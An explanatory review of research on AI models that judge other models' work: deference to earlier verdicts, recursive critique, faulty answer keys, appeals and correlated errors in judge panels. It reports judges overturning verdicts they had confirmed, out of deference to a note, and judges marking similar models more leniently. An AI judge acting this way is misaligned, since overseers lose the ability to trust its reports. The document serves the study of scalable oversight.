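The same data suggest that seeing a first verdict from an equally accurate judge would help. When two such judges disagree on a pass/fail question, each is right half the time. Out of 100 disagreements, Opus 4.7 would be wrong on 50, and the note would correct 32 of those but overturn 19 of the 50 right verdicts. Opus would end up right on 63 of the 100, compared with 50 without the note. All four judges would gain, because the note corrected a larger share of their wrong verdicts than it overturned of their right ones. The calculation assumes that an ordinary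 AI verdict would have the same effect as the expert's note, and that the judges' wrong verdicts would be as easy to correct in a real pipeline.

More careful checking explained only some of the corrections. A panel of three models attributed about a third of them to a check that the judge had previously skipped. In another 29%, the judge adopted the note's conclusion without new evidence, and the note happened to be right. In the rest, the judge interpreted the same evidence differently.

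When the note led the judge to overturn a correct verdict, the judge had often found the right answer first. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and met the requirements, then failed the agent, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." Three people independently classified 97 harmful reversals and put 73% of them in this category. Deferring to a real expert can be reasonable, but here the note offered no evidence against what the judge had confirmed directly.

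### How the source and wording of a note change its effect

In a separate experiment, Brown and colleagues varied the source of the note. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts at a task and a fixed list of seven or nine kinds of error, and Sonnet marked which kinds were present. The note then asserted that the errors on the list were present, and the researchers counted how many previously unmarked kinds Sonnet now marked.

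| Source named in the note | Share of unmarked errors that Sonnet went on to mark |
|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Unnamed reviewer | 68.5% |
| No source | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Earlier AI judge | 38.1% |

These percentages measure how much the note influenced the judge. They are not error rates, because the experiment had no known answers for the individual kinds of error. They suggest that a judge gives an earlier AI verdict less weight than an expert's, but still a good deal.

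The note's wording mattered as much as its source. Sonnet marked 46–65% of the remaining errors when the note presented an expert's finding as fact, but only 22–24% when it was worded as a request to verify the finding. With an automated checker as the source, changing "definitely" to "possibly" reduced the share from 62% to 22%. On the original pass/fail task, a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still overturned 8% of correct verdicts across the four judges, compared with 26% for the confident expert's note.

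Brown and colleagues also tried four safeguards on Sonnet 4.6, in a test where the expert's note initially led the model to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts. The last column is calculated from their results, using the earlier method for two equally accurate judges.

| Safeguard | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net gain per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 6 |
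| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% | 3.5 |
| Specific evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% | 1.5 |
| Judging guide based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | 2.5 |
| Second pass that audits failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | 6.5 |

The instruction not to defer is the best protection against a note written to mislead. But it also removes more than half of the corrections, so it would make a first verdict from an equally good judge less useful. Brown and colleagues conclude that judges need to weigh earlier verdicts against their own evidence, which none of the four safeguards reliably made them do.

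### False statements that a reviewer can look up

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far less deference when they planted a specific factual error. Eight models acted as judges in 120 real US Supreme Court cases. Each judge could read the case's facts and excerpts from both sides' oral arguments. The researchers changed one procedural fact in one side's argument, most often what the lower court had decided, and left the correct version in the record.

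The judges repeated the error as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). The true rate may be lower, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 cases they checked. But the judges rarely pointed out the error. They openly corrected it in 9% of rulings when given a plain instruction and in 25% when given a list of a judge's duties. Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning the error. The outcome is the same, but a reader can't tell that one side had misstated the record.

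The error was probably easier to resist in the court task than it would be in verdict review. The false statement came from an advocate, and the judge could settle it by looking up one fact, whereas a bare verdict such as "some requirements are unmet" contains no single fact that a reviewer could look up and reject. The instructions also required each ruling to say what the lower court had held, which directed the judge to the fact that the researchers had usually altered. Some models may also have remembered the case.

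Another of their experiments comes closer to verdict review. One agent, acting as area chair for a scientific conference, read a paper, its reviews and the author's reply, then recommended acceptance or rejection. A second agent, the program chair, received the recommendation and all the same documents. The reviews were deliberately misleading, with three vague ones arguing against the conference's actual decision and one detailed one supporting it. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases. When told to decide independently and override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. But every program chair saw the recommendation, so the two agents may have agreed because they read the same documents in the same way.

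Xie and colleagues also cite question-answering experiments by Qu, Fu and Hu, in which simulated peers misled models that were initially right far more easily than they corrected models that were initially wrong. This is the opposite of the pattern in Brown and colleagues' data. A developer therefore can't assume that a reviewer will defer mainly to first verdicts that are right, and has to test it with both right and wrong ones.

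Real appeals offer a possible but so far weak test. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,351 Chinese court cases with both the original judgment and the judgment on appeal. A model receives the original judgment and any new facts and must write the appeal judgment. On 1,000 test cases, half of them reversals, the best system matched the appeal court's decision to affirm or reverse 67.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When one model reflected on its own answers, its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 54.0%.

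The appeal courts reversed only 10.7% of the cases in the full collection, so a system that affirmed every judgment would match 89.3% of their decisions. A model that was right 67.2% of the time on both affirmances and reversals would match far fewer. Every model saw the original judgment, and the published results don't separate wrongful affirmances from wrongful reversals, so the experiment can't show whether seeing that judgment helped the models or made them defer to it.

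### Choosing what to show

Hiding the first verdict is the simplest choice. Kapetanovic and colleagues used blind judging as the baseline in their experiments, and they recommend leaving out irrelevant details of earlier evaluations where the workflow allows it. Blind review keeps the second verdict independent, and the developer can still use the first one afterwards. For example, the pipeline could keep the first verdict unless the blind reviewer disagrees with high confidence. This would give the 87.5% accuracy in the earlier example, provided that the reviewer's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

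A reviewer that isn't shown the first verdict still needs to see the rest of the case. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), what a judge could see mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though their prices differed by a factor of at least ten. On two kinds of task, when a judge couldn't see the material that answers had to be consistent with, revisions based on its feedback made the answers worse.

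A reviewer could also give its own verdict first and then see the earlier one. The developer could then compare the reviewer's independent verdict with its revised one to measure whether the revision helped. But models can abandon a right answer when challenged, so the revised verdict shouldn't automatically replace the independent one. Brown and colleagues compared verdicts with and without the note, but in separate runs, so the judge never saw its own earlier verdict.

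Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a related safeguard. Their judges compared summaries by language models with summaries by older software, labelled by type of author, sometimes with the labels swapped. In one procedure, the judge had to write down evidence from the texts before scoring and ranking the summaries, and could not change that evidence later. The judge's rankings and explanations then depended less on the labels. The labels weren't earlier verdicts, though, and a more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

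Giving the reviewer the reasons without the verdict would let it check specific claims, but the reasons often reveal the verdict, since a list of serious faults implies a rejection. The developer can reduce this problem by turning each reason into a question, such as whether a particular file is missing. The closest evidence is indirect. Sonnet reacted much less to findings it had to verify, and the court judges rarely repeated a false statement they could look up, but neither experiment compared reasons alone with reasons plus a verdict.

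A reviewer that sees the full record has the most information to use, but also the most opinions it could defer to. The adjudicator in the finite-element study, for instance, received three judges' labels and reasons with the judges' names removed. Removing names may not make a verdict neutral, since a note without a source moved Sonnet more than one attributed to an AI judge in Brown and colleagues' test. The order of the opinions can also matter. In a small test with 50 papers, *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o gave the first peer review a weight of 0.255 when merging several, compared with 0.193 for human committees.

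A record can also be incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave judges texts and a record of which documents were current, and the judges missed problems that the record left out. With a warning that the record might be incomplete, three of the four judges again caught most or all of these problems, but their false alarms also returned to about the level without any record. The warning seems to have made them rely on the texts instead of the record, though checking each entry in the record against the texts would have been better.

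## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

A reviewer can correct the first judge's mistakes without being better at the task, if recognising an error takes less ability than avoiding it. Whether it takes less ability depends on the error.

Suppose a judge has accepted a program that is meant to return the largest number in a list. The program starts with the value 0 and replaces it whenever a larger number appears. A reviewer that tries the list −5, −3 gets back 0, which isn't in the list, so the acceptance was wrong. The reviewer had to think of trying negative numbers, but it didn't need to know how to write the program, and anyone can repeat the test. But if the reviewer tries ten lists and finds no failure, the program may still be faulty.

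A false belief about a fact is much harder to catch. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with answers. One question concerns telephones that a company leases for two years. The accounting standard IFRS 16 allows a simplified treatment for leases of up to 12 months and for leases of low-value items. The expert's answer applies this treatment to the telephones as low-value items and arrives at an expense of $7,875 for the first nine months. A model that believes the simplified treatment covers only short leases will get this wrong, and as a judge it will probably reject the expert's answer and accept one that contains its own mistake. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer with the same belief would confirm the verdict.

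### People who check other people's answers

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger version of the assumption in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They proposed that criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, just as criticising an answer is easier than producing one, and that this pattern continues at higher levels. For example, a critique of a long mathematical proof already points to the steps that matter, so someone checking the critique has less to search through.

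The 32 participants, all with bachelor's degrees, worked on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first stage, a participant simply answered the question. At the second, a participant read two people's answers and reasoning, criticised them and gave an answer. At the third, a participant read two of these critiques and the original answers, then gave an answer. On mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college-entrance examination, accuracy rose from 66.3% for initial answers to 82.5% for critiques and 90.6% for critiques of critiques.

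Part of this gain could come from the extra work alone. A critique of critiques uses two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five answers once the final reading is included. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote among five separate answers and with a vote among critiques that took the same total effort.

| Questions | One answer | One critique | Critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
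|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |

Critiques of critiques did better than a vote among answers in all five subjects, but voting alone produced more than half of the improvement over a single answer, including about 15 of the 24 percentage points gained in mathematics. The evidence for adding the second level of criticism is weaker. Its advantage over a vote among ordinary critiques was four points in mathematics, under three on the figure puzzles and about one or less elsewhere. A single question is worth 1.6 points.

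Another control tested whether the last participant was only following the majority. A simple vote among the two answers and two critiques that this person had read would have scored 81.3% in mathematics, so the participants' own judgment improved on the vote. In mathematics, a critique of critiques took slightly longer than an answer, at an average of 15.5 minutes compared with 14.6. In Chinese reading it was faster, at 10.3 minutes compared with 17.8.

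Participants at every stage answered the original question, so those who could solve it themselves could ignore the material they received. The experiment therefore shows that people answer better after reading other people's work, which isn't quite the same as showing that they can check answers they couldn't have produced.

A second experiment comes closer to that. The same participants received harder questions. In mathematics, they scored 43.8% when working alone, while the model Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. After reading two of the model's answers, the participants scored 68.8%, more than the model. They scored 70.3% when they also read the model's critiques, but 65.6% with one more level of critique. Across two subjects and two models, people beat the average accuracy of the model outputs from the previous stage in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 1.6 to 8.6 points.

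Voting may partly explain these gains too, because Wen and colleagues compared the participants here with the model's average output rather than with a vote among several outputs. They had also removed every question that the model always or never answered correctly. On the remaining questions, the model's two answers would often disagree, which shows a reader that at least one is wrong.

### Models that check their own answers

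The pattern mostly did not appear when models did every step. Wen and colleagues had models answer questions from tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, criticise the answers, and then criticise those critiques. In most settings, critiques at every level did little or no better than the first answers.

Results were better on a harder subset of questions, where a model's first answers were right some of the time but less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B rose from 31.7% for answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three levels of criticism. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Gemma 2 9B rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with the first critique, then fell to 34.7%. Some of this improvement may come from selecting questions with low first scores. Some of those scores were low partly by chance, so a fresh set of answers would probably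 have scored a little higher too.

Wen and colleagues then sorted the first-level critiques by the quality of the two answers the model received. The table gives the critic's accuracy in each case.

| Answers shown to the critic | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

A critic can contribute most when one answer is right and the other wrong. Qwen was right on 55.5% of these pairs, hardly better than picking an answer at random, and Gemma did worse than that. When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never found the right answer. Gemma did so more often, but it also gave a wrong answer on more than a third of the pairs in which both answers were right.

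Both models are small and date from 2024, so a current model would probably do much better on all three rows.

### How many wrong answers a lenient judge accepts

Jain and colleagues had 14 models check comments meant to help pupils fix faulty programs. Each model read the program, the assignment, the failed tests and the comment, then decided whether the comment was valid. No single test could settle this, because a comment can describe the fault correctly and still suggest a repair that doesn't work.

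Some of the invalid comments should have been easy to catch. According to the published counts, 91 of the 453 referred to code that wasn't in the pupil's program. A judge that checked only for such references would reject about 20% of the invalid comments, and most of the 14 models rejected fewer than 25%.

Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, and a developer uses it to filter 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. The judge accepts 864 right answers and 75 wrong ones. Wrong answers made up 10% of the pool before filtering and still make up 8% afterwards.

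A second judge with the same rates but independent errors would help somewhat. If the developer keeps only the answers that both judges accept, about 56 wrong answers remain among 886, or 6.3%. If the second judge tends to miss the same errors as the first, the number of wrong answers stays closer to 75.

Not all judges are lenient. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of AI answers to questions about statutes, compared an AI judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human ratings. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. It tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but left out detail, whereas the human raters would accept them. The table applies this judge's rates, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro from Jain and colleagues' study, to the same pool of 1,000 answers.

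| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge of code comments (96% / 25%) | 75 | 36 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on code comments | 47 | 146 | 5.8% |
| Judge of legal answers | 3 | 135 | 0.4% |

The table shows that the first and last judges need different reviewers, but it doesn't rank the models, because their tasks differ. The lenient judge needs a reviewer that re-examines acceptances and can find errors in answers that look right. A reviewer for the strict judge could concentrate on rejections, where it would mainly have to recognise a right answer in unexpected wording. An evaluator who only wants to know the share of right answers can instead correct the total for the judge's error rates.

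### Questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick and colleagues directly measured how a model's ability to answer a question affects its ability to judge answers to it. Six models answered the 160 finance questions and another 40 on mathematics and reasoning, and experts marked all 1,200 answers. Five of the models then judged the answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong.

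The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement). The judge received no reference answer in some runs, its own answer to the question in others, and an expert's answer in others.

| GPT-4o's task | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers, question it had got right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
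| Choose between two answers, question it had got wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Grade one answer, question it had got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Grade one answer, question it had got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o was a much worse judge on questions it couldn't answer. The main problem seems to be missing knowledge, since the expert's answer restored most of the agreement, though hard questions might be hard to grade for other reasons too. Phi-4, another judge, did no better than chance at choosing between two answers when it had got the question wrong itself, but its kappa rose to 0.75 when it was given the expert's answer.

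Developers sometimes ask a judge to solve the problem before grading an answer. When GPT-4o had to choose between two answers, this helped on questions it could solve and hurt on those it couldn't. Usually neither the judge nor the developer can identify which questions the judge can solve.

A correct reference can matter more than a better judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller model than GPT-4o, reached a kappa of 0.63 with the expert's answer on questions it had got wrong, about twice GPT-4o's figure without a reference. A model can also write the reference if people verify it. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with the expert's answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers put a mistake into the reference. An unverified reference is therefore risky. Krumdick and colleagues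 checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15.

All these judges are old, and a current model could answer more of the questions. But a reviewer is most useful on the cases the first judge got wrong, and many of those will be questions the first judge couldn't answer. A reviewer of similar ability and training often won't be able to answer them either. A reviewer that is no better overall but knows different things is more likely to help, and so is a weaker one that is given a verified answer.

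The judge also has to use the reference it receives. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges reference answers that contradicted the judges' own knowledge and told them to grade by those references. A good judge should do so, because the reference may be more recent than its training data. GPT-4o's accuracy at applying the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions when the reference was a randomly chosen wrong answer. The judges often rejected answers that plainly matched the reference.

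The problem was much smaller when the false reference was plausible, and it almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own belief. Newer models that reason before answering also did better. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the randomly chosen references. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

### When the answer key is wrong

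A judge that follows the answer key will repeat the key's mistakes. This matters more as the models being tested improve, because mistakes in the test then cause a larger share of their apparent errors.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to examine answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that had been marked wrong on four physics benchmarks. The physicists attributed only 12 of 250 rejections to a mistake by the model. In 95 cases, the model's answer was right but the grader rejected it. In the other 143, the question or the reference answer was flawed.

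| Benchmark | Rejections examined | Faulty question or key | Grader's mistake | Model's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Most of the grader's mistakes came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. On one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program gave the model no credit. An AI judge could easily have corrected this. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, which already use AI judges, the graders made only 7 of the 120 mistakes. The question or key was at fault in 104, and a second AI judge with the same key would probably have upheld most of those rejections.

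The doctoral students who reviewed these four benchmarks saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have influenced them. Two of them reviewed 196 of the cases independently and agreed on 71%, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. The audit covered only rejections, so it can't show how often the graders accepted a wrong answer. It also means that Ansari and colleagues then removed only faulty questions that the model had failed, which helps explain why its score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

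Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter theory, avoids this last problem because experts reviewed every question, whatever the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 of those and dropped the other. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same AI grader.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in *TheoPhysEval*, with 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. They regarded an AI judge as another source of error, so they rewrote the problems to have numerical answers that a program could compare instead. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several problems. When the researchers went back to the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. The model's final score was 49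 out of 50.

### What the judged model can add by appealing

A strong model's disagreement with the answer key is itself evidence that the key is wrong. Suppose the key is right on 900 of 1,000 questions and a model on 950, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. A judge that follows the key rejects the model's answer 145 times. The model is right and the key wrong in 95 of those cases, or 66%. If the model were right on only half the questions, the judge would reject 550 answers, and the model would be right in 50 of those cases, or 9%. The same appeal therefore deserves more attention when it comes from a stronger model.

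If the model appeals every rejection, the fact that it appealed gives the reviewer no new information. But the reasons in the appeal can help, because they may make a hard check easy. One HLE-Physics question is about the angles between stars seen by two observers moving relative to each other, and asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). The key gives −√2, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 2 − √2. Solving the problem takes some knowledge of relativity. But a cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative, and the key must be wrong. A reviewer that couldn't solve the problem could still follow this argument. Debate relies on the same advantage, since a critic can point the judge to a particular flaw.

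The argument shows that the key is wrong, but not that the model is right, since it would support any other positive answer equally well. A reviewer that accepts the argument should withdraw the rejection and set the question aside until someone has derived the answer. One PRISM-Physics question cannot be answered because it asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector but gives neither the distance nor the speed. The key gives 33 nanoseconds. The model replied that the question lacked the necessary information, which a reviewer can confirm by reading the question.

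This only works if the reviewer is allowed to say the key is wrong, since a reviewer that must grade by the key will dismiss even a sound appeal. But a reviewer that is free to ignore the key may replace a correct answer with its own false belief, as the judges did when they received references they didn't believe. It would be safer to tell the reviewer to rule only on the specific objection, for example whether the two expressions are equal or whether the question gives a distance.

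Strong models also make mistakes that they would uphold on appeal. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra failed three more of Chandra and colleagues' problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible to solve. Checking such a claim is harder than noticing a missing distance. Asking the same model again may not help either. In all four attempts at a problem about particle interactions, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found three quantities, 48, 16 and 128. The answer should have been their sum, but the model added their reciprocals each time. Comparing the four attempts on appeal would not have exposed the mistake, but a reviewer could have found it by rereading the question, without redoing the physics.

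## Panels of judges, discussion and synthesis

A developer who doesn't trust a single judge can ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three judges each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are. If p is each judge's accuracy, this happens with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³,

which is 0.896 when p is 0.8. The panel is right almost 90% of the time, although each of its members is right only 80% of the time.

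The developer can get the same accuracy for less by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree. As in the earlier example, two such judges agree on 68 of 100 questions and are right on 64 of those. A third vote couldn't change the majority on those 68. The third judge decides the other 32 and gets 80% of them right, while either of the first two would get only half. This brings the total number of correct answers to 89.6.

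The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For an odd number n of judges, as *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) sets out, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

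where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With p at 0.8, five judges reach 94.2% and nine reach 98.0%. The effect reverses for judges that are right less than half the time: three judges with an accuracy of 40% have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time.

The theorem assumes that judges make errors independently. Suppose every judge gets the same 10 of the 100 questions wrong and makes 10 other errors independently. Each judge is still right 80% of the time, but a majority of three gets 86.9% right instead of 89.6%, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 90%.

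### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. The panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right one.

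For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over the 36 pairs on MNLI was 0.391.

This average can be turned into an effective number of votes. The average of k independent votes varies 1/k as much as a single vote, measured by variance. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (k − 1)φ, so the panel is only as steady as a smaller panel of independent judges, with

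n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

members. For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Five judges would already provide 1.96 effective votes, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated the panel with independent votes, giving each simulated judge the same accuracy and typical confusions as the real judge. The last column of the table comes from RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

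| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best member by two items in a thousand, fewer than the eleven ties that Kohli had to break arbitrarily. On the other three datasets, the best judge alone did clearly better than the panel.

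Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would be if the judges were independent. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Their accuracy on the other items was 63.1%, so unanimity was still evidence that a verdict was correct. But about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, compared with an expected one in about 5,000 for independent judges.

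Some of these errors are debatable. On 51 items, all nine judges disagreed with the most common human label. Of these, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the same label as the panel. Ambiguous items make errors coincide even among people. Ten labels drawn at random from the human annotations of each MNLI item amount to only 5.8 effective votes. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the nine judges amounted to only about two effective votes, and did so on RewardBench too, where the right answers don't depend on a human vote.

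Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from about 0.44 for models from the same company to 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it. Rewording the instruction left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2%.

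### Why better weights recover little

A majority vote counts good and poor judges equally, so a developer might give better judges more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives an artificial example in which four agents are always right and five guess between two answers. The majority is wrong only when all five guessers are wrong, which happens once in 32 cases. In this example, a rule that also uses what the pattern of agreement shows about each agent is never wrong.

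Weighting Kohli's judges helped much less. Weighting them by accuracy raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method called Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's reliability without known answers, lowered it to 70.7%. Weights that also penalised judges for sharing errors reached 72.4% on MNLI and 94.1% on RewardBench, but they reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. This last method was unstable, and none of the others closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one.

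One reason is that the judges were about equally accurate, ranging from 64.4% to 71.8% on MNLI, so weights based on accuracy were close to equal and rarely changed the outcome. Dawid–Skene also has a problem with correlated judges, because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and judges that make the same mistakes agree with each other.

Fixed weights also favour the same judges on every item, even though the judges who are right change from item to item. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a rule that always picked a correct judge when there was one would have scored 94.9%. No weighting could have helped on the remaining 51 items, because no judge had voted for the right label.

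*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that does adapt, by choosing a jury for each case. On one task, a plain average of all the judges again did worse than the best single judge, scoring 0.58 against 0.63. A jury with weights fitted by regression scored 0.65, and the jury chosen case by case scored higher still. So a panel can beat its best member, but the best panel here needed a trained selector.

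### Panels compared with the average judge

Kohli's panel looks better when compared with a typical member. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. Kohli points out that *Replacing Judges with Juries*, the early proposal for panels of different models, made this kind of comparison. Its favourable results are therefore compatible with the finding that the best judge does as well as the panel.

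The relevant comparison depends on what the developer knows. Without known answers, the developer can't identify the best judge, and a panel protects against choosing a bad one. The best judge also changes with the task. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at judging whether it was complete.

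*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends comparing the panel with the best single model on labelled validation data, and adopting the panel only if it does better. The gain may be small. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, taking the median of four judges improved on the most accurate comparable judge by at most 1.0 to 2.3 points, depending on the setting.

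The gain from using a panel was smaller still in *SLMJury*, which formed all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best small models. The judges marked 64,824 answers with access to a reference solution. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference of about 39 verdicts. The worst panel was right 88.82% of the time. Each panel needed three times as many verdicts as a single judge.

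In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored hospital diagnoses that panels of medical experts had already scored. On every dimension, the jury agreed with the experts more closely than a second human panel did. On one measure, agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 for the jury and from 0.11 to 0.40 for the second panel. However, the second panel's figures are based on only 30 cases, while the jury's are based on 300 diagnoses. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of using several models from the ability of the individual models.

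### Stronger models share more errors

The evidence so far suggests that better models are less independent of one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both had answered wrongly.

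On the first leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second, whose questions mostly have more options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Pairs of models from the same company agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the company.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options seem plausible to almost anyone. Faulty answer keys could also contribute to the trend with accuracy, because two strong models that both find the right answer appear to share an error when the key is wrong. But Kim and colleagues found a similar trend on a third task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Human ratings served as the known answers for that task, so the trend doesn't depend on the answer keys of the two leaderboards.

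In a test where a judge's own answers served as the key, the judge overestimated models weaker than itself because it gave them credit when they made the same mistakes it did. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were incorrect.

The same effect can look like favouritism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges, without an answer key, mark other models' written answers to up to 8,707 difficult questions. They separately measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their multiple-choice answers to the same questions, adjusting for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

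All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). When Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy, similarity still correlated with the judges' marks, at between 0.35 and 0.65.

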